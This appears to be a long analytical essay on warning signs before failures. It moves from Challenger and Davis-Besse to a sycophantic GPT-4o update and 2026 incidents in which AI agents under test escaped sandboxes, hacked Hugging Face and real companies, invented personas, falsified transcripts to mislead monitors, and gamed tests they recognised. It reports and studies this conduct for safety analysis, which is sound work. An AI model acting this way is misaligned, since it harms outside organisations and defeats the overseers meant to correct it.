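In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant found a cavity about the size of an American football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked fitting, and the acid had eaten through around 17 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick remained beneath the cavity. Engineers had put it there to resist corrosion, not to hold back water at 150 times atmospheric pressure. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling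 water rapidly and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems. Nobody was hurt, so the incident was a near miss.

The green ratings covered unplanned shutdowns, the availability of safety equipment and other things that matter in a reactor accident. One indicator measured the volume of cooling water leaks, which is a sensible way to detect a pipe about to break, but the leak at Davis-Besse was small. The damage depended on where the water was going and how long the acid in it had stayed there, and no coloured indicator measured the thickness of the steel.

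Inspectors could have found the damage by cleaning and examining the lid thoroughly. Other clues included filters in the plant that kept clogging with boric acid and rust. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the commission's inspections and assessments had given it inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. The commission did not rate the failure red until 2003, a year after the workers found the hole.

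Davis-Besse needed a different remedy from the two BP disasters. BP could have looked at its process-safety figures instead of its injury rate. At Davis-Besse, the coloured indicators already tracked reactor safety, and the missing measurement was of one part of the vessel that people had assumed was sound.

### A model that users liked too much

AI companies can make the same kind of mistake, and OpenAI describes one in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

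Before release, OpenAI ran the model on prepared questions without real users. These offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by measures like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people use the product.

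Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. It had to weigh positive numbers from users against a vague feeling among a few people. It launched the model because of the user signals, and later called this "the wrong call".

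The user ratings were more misleading than the injury rates at Texas City, which had little to do with explosions. People often enjoy flattery, so a more sycophantic model may well get better ratings, and an analyst who looked only at those ratings could mistake a growing problem for an improvement. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which it thought had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. The release test then measured whether users liked a model trained partly on user approval, so it could not provide an independent check on that training.

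Expert testers presumably also have vague doubts about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI does not say in its account how often this happens, so the case does not show that the company should always follow its testers' instincts. OpenAI said it would add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when the numbers look good. Adding sycophancy evaluations is like adding well kicks to BP's summary. It should catch the same failure next time, but it will not reveal the next behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

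### Capability, tendency and environment

A "safety evaluation" may test what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what the system around it would allow it to do.

| What is tested | Typical question | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model find and exploit a flaw in a secure computer when it tries its hardest? | Whether it would cause harm with the abilities it does have |
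| Tendency | How often does the model break rules, deceive users or flatter them in normal work? | What happens in situations unlike the test, or when a user wants to do harm |
| Environment | If the model tried to reach the internet, would the controls stop it? | Harm that passes through permitted channels, such as the model's answers |

The tests also need different methods. A capability test is meant to find the best a model can do, so testers give the model good tools and many attempts. One success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach.

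A test of tendency estimates how often a model misbehaves, so its prompts have to resemble real use. Even then, a model that recognises the test may behave differently. By the 3/n rule, a model that never misbehaves in 1,000 independent test runs could still misbehave up to about 30,000 times in ten million runs.

Testing an environment is closer to ordinary computer security. Engineers can check which passwords a program has access to, try to break out of the test system themselves, and confirm that the command to stop a model works. They may not need the AI model for any of this. But each result applies to only one set-up, and changing a single setting can make it out of date. A company may have excellent results for its model and still run it in a badly configured system, as happened in some of the agent incidents of 2026.

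People can easily take a good result on one of these tests as reassurance about what another test measures. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and probably its riskiest. That seems less paradoxical given that only the first part of the description is about tendencies. Even Huang and colleagues' indicator for loss of control, which covers both tendencies and capabilities, scores only models, so the score stays the same if a customer changes the risk by giving a model the wrong permissions.

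A strong result in one area does not always make up for a weak one elsewhere. A model's willingness to write attack code matters much less if it cannot write code that works, and if it can, a secure test system may contain its mistakes while engineers study them. But the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did harm through the conversations that OpenAI had built the product to provide. It did not need any unusual ability or have to escape from anything, so a perfect containment score would have made no difference.

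## Why warnings that are seen get judged tolerable

At Texas City and Davis-Besse, managers were reassured by numbers that had little to do with the danger they faced. In other disasters, someone saw that the right measurement was abnormal and decided to carry on. That decision isn't always careless, because most abnormal readings aren't followed by harm. Each time nothing goes wrong, the next decision to carry on looks more reasonable.

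### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to hold the gas in. Engineers had found erosion on an O-ring after the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981, although the designers had not expected the gas to damage the seals at all.

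In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how engineers responded to damage in the rubber rings that sealed the shuttle's booster joints, and found that they had broken few rules. After each sign of damage, they investigated, concluded that the ring could survive much worse and that a second ring would back it up, and formally accepted the risk. They then judged the next flight against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Flights without damage made the problem seem to have gone away, and once damage became frequent it attracted less attention. In 1985 one ring failed to seal and gas reached its backup. NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight that followed.

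By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That record was compatible with a risk as high as one in eight per flight, according to the 3/n rule.

The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. Their evidence looked weak because they had compared only the flights with damaged rings, and some of those flights had taken off in warm weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and Challenger took off in near-freezing weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later added the undamaged flights to the comparison. The rings had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

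Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, still saw the damage as dangerous and had warned in writing six months earlier that a failed joint could kill people. Vaughan's theory therefore explains the years of acceptance better than it explains the last evening, when managers heard a clear objection and set it aside.

### Lucky escapes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University tested how people judge a risk that happens to turn out well. Participants, including NASA staff, read about the manager of an unmanned spacecraft who made the same questionable decisions in every version of the story. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and in a third was saved from a fault only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

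In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on or wait when a storm threatened. Everyone received the same odds that driving would damage the rover. Participants who also learned that earlier rovers had come through such conditions unharmed were more likely to drive and felt that the danger was lower.

A lucky escape can be evidence of safety if nobody knows the odds. Suppose a team thinks a storm is equally likely to carry a 10% or a 40% chance of disaster, so its overall estimate is 25%. After one escape, the team should lower that estimate to 22%, and after five in a row, to about 13%. But Dillon and Tinsley's participants were told the odds, so the earlier escapes should not have changed their minds unless they doubted the figures.

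People can also learn from how a near miss happened. The safe return of a shuttle with an eroded O-ring is mildly reassuring, but the erosion is direct evidence that the seal does not work as designed. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risk after a near miss if its description led them to see it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. The choices were hypothetical, in scenarios about hurricane evacuation, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water drilling, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in a real control room.

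### Bad news that does not reach the top

Sometimes the people who judge a warning tolerable have heard only part of it. Dmitry Chernov and Didier Sornette examined about 25 cases, including Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and Deepwater Horizon, in *Man-made Catastrophes and Risk Information Concealment* (2016). They use "concealment" both for deliberate secrecy and for information that fails to reach the people who need it because an organisation is complex or communicates badly. Soviet officials, for example, kept quiet about a 1975 accident near Leningrad at a reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's, so the Chernobyl operators could not learn from it.

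Their later book, *Critical Risks of Different Economic Sectors* (2020), draws on more than 500 incidents, accidents and disasters. The collection is large enough to show how widely such problems occur, but it cannot show how much concealment raises the risk because it contains only cases that went wrong. When concealment is the cause, an investigator may find that, for the same danger on the same day, one office had an alarming reading and the next had an ordinary one.

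### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the problem back to the spring. The report is the main source for what OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off some of the safeguards that normally keep them from hacking. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated computer environments meant to contain each agent (a copy of a model working on its own task). The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared package server. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had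 trained to be very persistent. Others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible.

The first signals came during training, on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, until agents that were meant to work separately had a message board. By 26 May some had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. This could have looked like an ordinary nuisance, since models often look for shortcuts, usually by searching for answers online, and developers patch the loopholes as they find them. Training continued, and OpenAI does not say in its report whether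 the team told anyone else.

On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the package server. The next day a security tool raised an alert about scanning activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a hacking test. They saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but did not find the loss of administrator control until July. Scanning a network is a normal step in hacking, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

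The agents used the package server so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found that agents had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about, rebuilt the system and reported the flaw to the server software's maker. The people in charge saw this as a security hole that their staff had found and closed. They did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

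OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on its own systems, and on 20 July its investigators realised that the two companies were probably tracing the same intruders. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

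### Who knew what

By early July, people at OpenAI collectively had most of the information needed to recognise the danger. A team had known since May that agents were communicating and getting online. The on-call staff knew in June that agents were using the board to move through the network. The leaders who handled the July outage knew that agents had taken over a server, but not that they had been cooperating for weeks. Vaughan called this kind of problem "structural secrecy", meaning that the way an organisation divides work keeps information from the people who need it, even when nobody intends to hide anything.

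OpenAI acknowledged in a companion article, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misalignment had contributed to the incident. Part of the difficulty was deciding who should handle the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A security engineer who finds a vulnerability fixes it, but someone who studies model behaviour might also have asked why the agents were looking for vulnerabilities and whether they would look for another.

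Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that two employees had emailed senior executives a different kind of warning months earlier. They worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a company spokesperson responded that OpenAI takes every security report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but recognised that it needed to improve faster.

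These emails are strong evidence that executives knew about a gap in monitoring, but weaker evidence that they ignored an unusually clear warning, because journalists looked for warnings after the incident.

How OpenAI treats people who raise concerns also affects what its leaders will hear next time. In October 2026 it fired three safety researchers who, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The researchers rejected that account and said they feared the firings would discourage open disagreement.

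### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and many recognised that this was outside their task. Most had already worked out how to generate the answer to any task, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. They joined the attack hoping to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers.

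Nearly all the records that Wijk and colleagues reviewed date from 7 July or later. Their review did not cover the incidents during training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The report therefore cannot show whether staff misjudged the signals in May and June.

The work was hard to check even within its scope. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators said nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

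### Were the signals alarming at the time?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* states that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of these signs. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the companion article, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". Both documents mention the benefit of hindsight. There is a case for either reading of each signal.

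| Signal | Reason to call it alarming | Reason to call it middling |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: message board and internet access | Agents had crossed two boundaries that OpenAI had set | Models often look for shortcuts, and staff had seen no serious harm |
| 27 June: scanning of the internal network | OpenAI was relying on the sandbox because some other safeguards were off | Scanning is normal in a hacking test, and responders had not found the loss of administrator control |
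| 5 July: administrator control of a server | Models under test had taken over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Responders had blocked the route and rebuilt the server |

The May signal looks middling, and even a dashboard might not have made it stand out. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level. Only the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. A chart of all unauthorised messages would have looked steady while the problem got worse. The proportion of agents misbehaving would not have looked dramatic either, since the 1,200 on the main message board were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched in the July tests.

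By 5 July, it was clear that something serious had happened, and the responders treated it that way by shutting down the server. The hardest decision to defend is restarting the tests two days later. Closing the security hole would have been enough if that were the whole problem, but the agents had already been looking for ways around their restrictions for weeks. Restarting was reasonable given what the leaders knew, but not given what people across the company collectively knew.

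The decision on 27 June falls in between, and here it may matter less whether the signal was alarming or middling, because tolerating a signal can be a mistake even when people correctly judge it to be middling. Suppose only one alert in 100 like that one leads to a serious intrusion. Pausing the test would still be worthwhile if an intrusion does more than 100 times as much harm as a pause. A pause would have delayed one evaluation, while the intrusion compromised another company and led to weeks of investigation and suspended research.

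The true rate could be much lower than one in 100, but we don't know because OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts came to nothing when its staff investigated them. It has not explained the responders' thinking either, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from employees. A fairer assessment would be to give outside security engineers the evidence available on 27 June, disguised and mixed with alerts that came to nothing, and ask them which tests they would stop.

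This disaster would be hard to classify in a list of disasters and the readings that preceded them. The reading before it was tolerable according to the advice on-call staff gave on 27 June, but alarming according to what responders found on 5 July. The same difficulty arose at Mount Ontake, where the official volcano alert level indicated less danger than the instrument readings did.

Tolerating the early behaviour may also have made it worse. The research model was still in training while the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. Letting the behaviour continue therefore probably helped to teach it to the model. NASA's acceptance of eroded O-rings, by contrast, did not change the O-rings themselves.

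### Would more monitoring have stopped it?

Before the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That page would have come about nine days before the alert on 19 July.

The claim is plausible, because the agents discussed what they were doing quite openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitors, specifically to catch this type of behaviour, and a familiar attack is easier to find than a new one. OpenAI also gave no figure for false alarms. A monitor that pages staff several times a night might have caught the agents, but staff would soon treat its pages as routine.

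Paging staff earlier would have helped only if they had acted on the alert. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the staff who investigated it let the run continue. OpenAI has therefore also told responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so this rule would have required them to pause the run if the alert had been classed among the most severe.

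OpenAI's new rule also shifts the burden of proof by treating uncertainty as a reason to stop. On the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers felt they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, which they could not do with the data they had.

The speed of the response also matters. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and gained control of the computer that part of the test system ran on.

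### The debate over AI warning shots

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an incident serious enough to convince people of a larger danger but limited enough to leave them time to respond. Some people expect several before any catastrophe, because weaker or clumsier systems should fail first. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that clear ones will come. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a warning shot and described it as evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed.

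OpenAI did change course. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also delayed its next model, Astra, which has since come out. OpenAI made these pauses partly because of the incident and partly because it was concerned about how good Astra might be at hacking.

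When OpenAI responded on 5 July, agents had already broken through their restrictions, cooperated without permission and taken over a server, but it had the tests running again within two days. After 20 July, when it knew that similar behaviour had harmed another company, it shut down the research model and suspended much of its work. The July intrusion was larger and more sophisticated, which justified some of the difference. Still, the contrast resembles Dillon and Tinsley's findings, because OpenAI made repairs after an incident that did no visible harm to outsiders and reconsidered its approach only after one that did.

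A warning also has to be noticed. After OpenAI's announcement, other developers, including Anthropic and Meta, disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic said it found its evidence only after OpenAI's disclosure. So the number of known incidents rose partly because people started looking, and the earlier lack of known incidents was weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed.

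Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave a much bleaker personal assessment. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, and was surprised by how much they cooperated and by their willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She also thought it might be the last warning this clear, because future agents might hide their actions better and companies might play down what they find. The agents in this incident were trying to deceive an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people.

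Her "halfway" is an impression of how far the agents' behaviour had moved, not a figure derived from a model or a count of incidents. The prediction about concealment has firmer support. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified records so that the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. Although the examples they found were small, obvious tests, the technique worked.

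OpenAI, by contrast, stresses that the circumstances were unusual, with a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. In its own later experiments, putting the models in the set-up it uses for ChatGPT cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary customers' use, but less so about research and testing inside AI companies, where developers often remove safeguards on purpose and the most capable models usually run first.

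The incident has also changed what people compare warnings with. In early 2026, finding a few dozen agents secretly sharing a message board during a test would have been remarkable. The same discovery could now seem mild compared with 700 agents attacking another company, and a responder deciding whether to stop a test may be more willing to let it run.

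## Why tests of AI models can look ordinary before a serious failure

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff saw signals and decided to carry on. Testers of AI models often have no such signals to judge, because their tests found no problems. The model may be safe, but the testers may also have run too few tests to catch a rare failure, or the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test.

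### How much a clean test rules out

The 3/n rule, also called the rule of three, assumes that a model fails with probability p on each run and that the runs are independent. The chance of no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The rule's limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so p is about 3/n.

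| Failures in n runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 6 | 11.8/n |

The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model that fails once in 5,000 runs will usually pass 1,000 tests, and the rule then gives it the same 0.3% limit as a model that never fails. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million runs without a failure, which is impractical when each run is a long task for an AI agent.

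The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble the runs people care about. If the failure needs an open internet connection and the test machines have none, even a million runs without a failure can't show how often the model would fail with a connection.

### Six runs in 141,006

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reports that a model gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of 141,006 runs. The six runs affected three organisations.

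That is about 4 runs per 100,000. At that rate, a check of 1,000 runs would have found nothing about 96% of the time, and testers would need around 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed them.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests.

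In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company of the same name online, and attacked that company instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the system as real but continued the attack.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke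 into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

The figure of 4 per 100,000 is less informative than it looks. Four of the six runs came from one scenario, with the same unlucky choice of company name, so they were hardly independent. The rate also combines two quantities:

rate of unauthorised access = share of runs with an open connection × rate among those runs

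Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 runs took place on misconfigured machines. If all of them did, a model with an open connection broke into a real system about once in 23,500 runs. If 1% did, the rate was about once in 235, and a check of 1,000 runs on those machines would probably have turned up several cases. Fixing the configuration brings the overall rate close to zero without changing the model, and a similar mistake at another testing company could raise it again.

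### Ten runs in 122

A few days before Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations, agents did something similar far more often in a cybersecurity test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to Mythos 5.

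| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

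The overall rate is about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's review, and most of the gap probably comes from the test conditions. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope, although agents also went beyond the scope in runs with proper instructions. The counting methods also differed, since AISI included failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only runs that gained access to someone else's systems.

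AISI was comparing two simulated networks, not measuring how often agents misbehave, and noticed the behaviour when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. If the runs were independent, nine in 43 would be compatible with a true rate for Mythos 5 of 10% to 36%. That range is too narrow because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used, so some runs influenced others. By the rule of three, the five models with no recorded misbehaviour could still have a combined rate of up to 7%.

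AISI had allowed internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It now says that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The long record of uneventful tests that made this arrangement look safe came from weaker models. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had resumed most of its testing by October, with tighter control of internet access and monitors that watch each test as it runs. The figure of 10 in 122 comes from the set-up AISI used before these changes.

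### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Developers can learn more from a small test than the number of failures. A model usually gives different answers to the same query, so each query has some chance of producing the unwanted behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. If it is one in a million, a tester who tries the query once will almost certainly see a harmless answer, but can still estimate the probability. For example, if the unwanted behaviour is producing an exact piece of text, the tester can multiply together the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word.

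The method then works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every query in the test set.
2. Look only at the highest ones, since a few unusual queries produce most of the risk.
3. Measure how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that the logarithm of this probability should shrink towards zero as a power of the number of queries.
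4. Extend that line to the number of queries expected after release, and read off how likely the worst query is to produce the behaviour.

An invented example shows why this can give warning when a count of failures cannot. Suppose the worst query in a test of 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹, and the worst in a test of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. Running ten times as many queries has cut the size of the exponent by a third, from 9 to 6. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10⁻⁴, the worst of 100,000 about 0.2%, and the worst of a million about 1.7%. The tester who ran 1,000 queries saw no failures, and had less than one chance in 1,000 of seeing any. But if users send a million queries after release, someone who repeats the worst one 100 times will probably get the unwanted answer.

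Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict when unwanted behaviours would emerge in sets of queries up to 1,000 times as large as those they had tested. The behaviours included helping to make dangerous chemicals and trying to gain power.

The method assumes that the pattern among the highest probabilities continues beyond the test and that the test queries resemble what people will ask after release. To satisfy the second assumption, Jones and colleagues suggest drawing queries from past use or a small public trial. They acknowledge that they did not estimate the uncertainty of their forecasts or check the fit of each curve as new evidence arrived. A developer could do both by tracking the highest elicitation probability during real use, which would show how close a model was getting to the behaviour before anyone saw it.

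Past use predicts future failures poorly when users change their habits, and even more poorly when the danger comes from the environment the model runs in. Nobody could have forecast Anthropic's incidents by extrapolating from tests on sealed machines, because the probability of breaking into a real company from those machines was zero for every query. The forecasts also assume that a model's answers are random draws from a fixed distribution, which becomes doubtful once the model can tell a test from real use.

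### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. It is common in recent models. In 96% of test runs for AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

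A laboratory called Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when they were being tested, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, June 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

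A model can consider that it might be in a test, dismiss the idea and behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure is weak evidence about behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's narrower measure. During an audit, an AI investigator examines a model's internal activity, and a second model scores the investigator's findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the audited model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice.

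| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

Testers most need to know whether awareness makes a model behave better or worse, and by how much. cheema objects that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 barely estimates this. If awareness didn't change the model's behavior in either direction, then a 43% score is harmless.

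If models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, the rule of three provides much less assurance. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but suspects a test in 96% of them. Only 40 runs then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the upper limit on its failure rate in those conditions is 3/40, or 7.5%. That is 25 times the 0.3% that testers would normally quote.

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test can misbehave much more often in real use than in tests. For example, a model might misbehave in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 2% when it does not. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs, it will misbehave in about 0.18% of them. If it is suspicious in only 10% of runs in real use, it will misbehave in about 1.8% of them, or about ten times the rate that the tests correctly measured.

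Some direct evidence suggests that awareness can have an effect this large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut that they were not supposed to take. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice began the prompt with a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

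The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But they fit the results from a wider set of similar traps, where Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next best model, Opus 5.5, about 30%. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a programming task that had a loophole but wasn't designed as a trap. peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, and that it mainly improved at avoiding recognisable traps. A buyer comparing the 10% and 30% scores would have concluded that Fable 5.2 was three times as honest.

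People often disagree about whether newer models behave better in tests because their training improved or because they recognise the test. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they examined after the British incident. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree over which of these explains the newer models' better behaviour. Both would produce the same test scores, so more tests of the same kind cannot show which is right. Telling the explanations apart would require tests that the models don't recognise as tests, or a comparison with the models' behaviour in ordinary use.

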